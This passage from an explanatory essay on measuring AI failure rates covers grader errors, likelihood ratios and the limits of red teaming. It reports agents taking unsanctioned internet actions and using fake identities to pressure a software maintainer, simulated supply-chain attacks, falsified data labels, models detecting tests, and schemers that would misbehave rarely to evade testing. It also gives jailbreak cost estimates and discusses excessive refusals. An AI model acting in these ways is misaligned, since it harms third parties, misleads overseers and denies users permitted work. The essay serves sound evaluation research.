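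$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

where the grader has processed $n$ turns and people have labelled $m_0$ good turns and $m_1$ failures to measure its error rates. Running the grader on more turns shrinks only the first term. For a rare failure the middle term dominates, so the labelling budget should go mostly on good turns.

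Lee and colleagues tested intervals of this kind on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. They used human votes on a tenth of the comparisons to measure GPT-4.1-mini's grading errors, then estimated six models' win rates on the rest. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough on this benchmark to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

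Win rates are an easy case because they are usually far from zero. For a failure with a prevalence of 20 per 100,000 and a grader with 90% sensitivity, Lee and colleagues' condition requires a false-positive rate below about 0.014%, or one good turn wrongly flagged in 7,000.

People make grading mistakes too. For Zhang and colleagues, two annotators independently labelled 80 of the food-ordering conversations and agreed on 90% of them. But one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three reviewers matched expert labels better than a single reviewer did. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the grader's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have swayed people to agree with it.

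When a failure is rare, false positives from human reviewers can undo the whole correction. If a reviewer wrongly marked 4 of the 4,000 unflagged turns as failures, the estimate would rise by about 100 per 100,000, which is five times the true prevalence. A second person who can't see the earlier verdicts should check every turn that the first reviewer marks as a failure.

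## What can a search result show without a rate?

One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case from July 2026. The institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

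A single run was enough to show that an agent can try to deceive strangers without anyone telling it to. The figure of 8% (10 in 122) is much harder to interpret, because AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that it seemed unsolvable by permitted means. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts".

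A clean sample can't prove that a model is incapable of a failure, because under the rule of three the failure could always be too rare to have appeared. Kaur compares a reproduced failure with a clean sample using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If a team's procedure has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a reproduced failure, such a report is about 100 times more probable from a model that can fail this way than from one that can't. If the failure is rare, a clean sample is almost equally probable from either model, so the ratio is close to 1.

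Without a rate, a search result shows only that a model can produce a failure, which is a weak claim. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking it can produce almost any failure. The claim is more useful if it includes the prompt, the settings and how often a rerun reproduces the failure.

### Failures that people cause on purpose

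For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find an input that causes a failure matters much more than how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a strange string of text that nobody would type by accident gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. The prevalence of this failure is zero until an attacker finds the string, but after that the attacker can reuse it at will and share it.

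*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting what a determined expert would spend.

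AISI measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested, so the time taken distinguishes well-defended systems from poorly defended ones better than whether a jailbreak exists. One system took an expert 10 minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took over 7 hours.

An attack success rate can also reflect an attacker's effort if it is reported with the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of attacks that planted instructions to hijack an agent. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. To predict the number of successful attacks in real use, OpenAI would also need to know how many people attack the model and how long they persist. Forecasts of the worst prompt in a large set also account for effort,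 in their case for attackers who can try thousands of prompts.

### Fixing a failure before measuring it

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, without waiting to learn how often agents behave like this. That was clearly right, since another occurrence could have done serious harm and little is lost by stopping a test. The same reasoning applies whenever a fix would be worth making even at the lowest plausible failure rate.

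Some fixes have serious side effects, and an inflated failure rate can make those side effects seem worth accepting. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training models only on adversarial prompts. After this training, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%, but the model's refusal rate on plain, harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%.

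Suppose a company used this fix on the chatbot that fails in 20 of every 100,000 turns, and the side effect was as large in real use. Per 100,000 turns, the fix would prevent at most 20 failures and cause about 27,500 extra refusals, or nearly 1,400 for each failure prevented. If the company believed that 30% of all turns failed, it would expect less than one extra refusal per failure prevented. A company might accept 1,400 refusals to prevent one set of working instructions for a poison, but probably not to prevent one invented court ruling.

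Unnecessary refusals can also cause harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Anthropic warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis, and lets security professionals apply for access with less blocking. When a dangerous failure is first found, a company should usually start with a narrow fix that it can reverse. It should estimate how often the failure occurs before making a broad, permanent fix.

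### How much one failure reveals about a rate

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model has an unacceptable failure rate $p_u$ or an acceptable one $p_s$. It runs $n$ independent prompts and sees $k$ failures. The probability of this result at a failure rate $p$ is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Dividing its value at $p_u$ by its value at $p_s$ gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_k = \left(\frac{p_u}{p_s}\right)^k\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-k}$$

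The team multiplies its prior odds that the rate is unacceptable by $\Lambda_k$, so the result counts against the model if $\Lambda_k$ is above 1 and in its favour if it is below 1. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one and uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests.

| Unacceptable rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
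|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 6.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the unacceptable rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.95 to 1 for the unacceptable rate |

At a rate of 1%, the team should expect about five failures, and at 0.5%, between two and three. Seeing only one is therefore evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, the team should expect half a failure on average, so seeing none would be unsurprising and only weak evidence against that rate.

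For small rates, $\Lambda_0 \approx e^{-n(p_u-p_s)}$ and $\Lambda_1 \approx 2e^{-n(p_u-p_s)}$. A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when $\Lambda_0\Lambda_1 = 1$. Since $p_s$ is half of $p_u$, this gives

$$2e^{-np_u} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = \frac{\ln 2}{n} \approx 0.13\%$$

Above 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, and below that it is weaker. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless, which seems fair for common failures. But the threshold depends on the hypotheses chosen. Here, one failure can at most double the odds, because the unacceptable rate is twice the acceptable one. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unacceptable one, a failure could raise the odds almost tenfold, and the threshold would move to about 0.25%.

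The calculation also covers only the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with each other and with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

### What a strong search reveals about prevalence

Red teamers don't draw prompts at random, so Kaur generalises the calculation. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole search finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in a safe model. For a single search,

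$$\Lambda_{\text{found}} = \frac{q_1}{q_0}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{not found}} = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing favours safety by 9 to 1. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the search succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, finding a failure favours the model being unsafe by only 1.06 to 1. The attack success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much the success rate differs between unsafe and safe models.

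The same formula can be used to calculate how strongly a search result favours one prevalence over another. Suppose a failure has a prevalence of either 2% or 0.02%, and a persistent red teamer would find it 99% of the time at the higher prevalence and 95% of the time at the lower. Finding it then favours the higher prevalence by only 1.04 to 1. Finding at least one failure in 100 random turns would favour the higher prevalence by about 44 to 1, even if the text of the failure were identical, because that happens 87% of the time at 2% and only 2% of the time at 0.02%. A failed search by the red teamer would be more informative than a successful one, favouring the lower prevalence by 5 to 1.

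Testers rarely know $q_1$ and $q_0$. They can estimate $q_1$ by running the search on a model known to have the problem, though Kaur notes that companies almost never report the result. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Testers must also count a search as one trial even when an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply.

Even without a rate, testers can try the same search on other models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 letter, security leaders defended the model by arguing that GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and Chinese models could reproduce the capability at issue. If they were right, a demonstration of that capability wouldn't show that the banned model was more dangerous than the others.

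### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, as does the earlier comparison of a jailbreak given 392 tries with one given a single try. The second, measurement validity, requires prompts that represent the harmful goals the testers care about and a grader that applies the intended definition of success.

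Chouldechova and colleagues tested how closely repeating a request could match a jailbreak. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but had tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the unaltered request.

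Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Part of the 83% may therefore come from the model properly answering reasonable requests.

### Why red teaming rarely shows that a model is safe

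Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* applies likelihood ratios to schemers, models that deliberately try to subvert their developers' safety measures. If a developer wants a test that blocks 95% of schemers but only 10% of other models, a non-schemer must be 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer (0.90/0.05). Even a test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model has a ratio of only 9 (0.90/0.10).

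A scheming model could pass a test by misbehaving very rarely. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million inputs and then deploys it on a billion, and the model attempts something catastrophic on a random one in every 100 million inputs. The test has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so a clean result is almost no evidence of safety, and the developer should still expect ten attempts after release. This strategy fails if the model gets only a few chances to cause a catastrophe. A scheming model could also wait for inputs that testers would struggle to fake, such as a million tokens of realistic company work.

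Searching harder may not help a developer identify a scheming model. Current models aren't robust, so a strong enough search will probably make any of them behave badly, and the developer can't tell whether it has caught a schemer or confused an ordinary model. Redwood Research still recommends some red teaming, because a careless schemer might give itself away.

The evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

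These objections are weaker for ordinary failures, such as invented court rulings, if the model behaves the same way whether or not the input looks like a test. In that case, finding no such failures in a large sample from real use is good evidence that they are rare.

### How to word a claim

The wording should depend on how the team got its evidence. For invented court rulings, a team could write:

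| Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| One confirmed failure | This model version can invent a court ruling. It did so on the attached prompt, and again when we reran it. We don't know how often this happens in ordinary use. |
| 60 failures on 200 new prompts similar to the first | On prompts we wrote to resemble one that had failed, the model invented a ruling 30% of the time (95% interval 24% to 37%). This does not estimate how often users see the failure. |
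| 104 failures in 499,200 graded replies from a random sample | In March, the model invented a ruling in about 21 of every 100,000 replies in the public chat service (95% interval 17 to 25, before allowing for grading errors). |

A team that searched and found nothing should state what it tried. If none of 520 prompts produced the failure, the team can say that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%. It shouldn't say that the model is safe, or that the failure doesn't occur in ordinary use.

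A rate on similar cases needs to be reported with the test conditions, because a small change in them can greatly change the rate. AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects during simulated hacking challenges. Astra did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI titled its account "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", and "in simulations" is an essential part of the claim.

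Rates from real tasks have limits too. OpenAI had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or about 63 per 100,000. To call this the rate of serious misbehaviour at OpenAI, the company would have to correct for the monitor's mistakes and show that the replayed tasks are representative of its employees' other coding tasks. A claim about outside customers would need a sample of their tasks.
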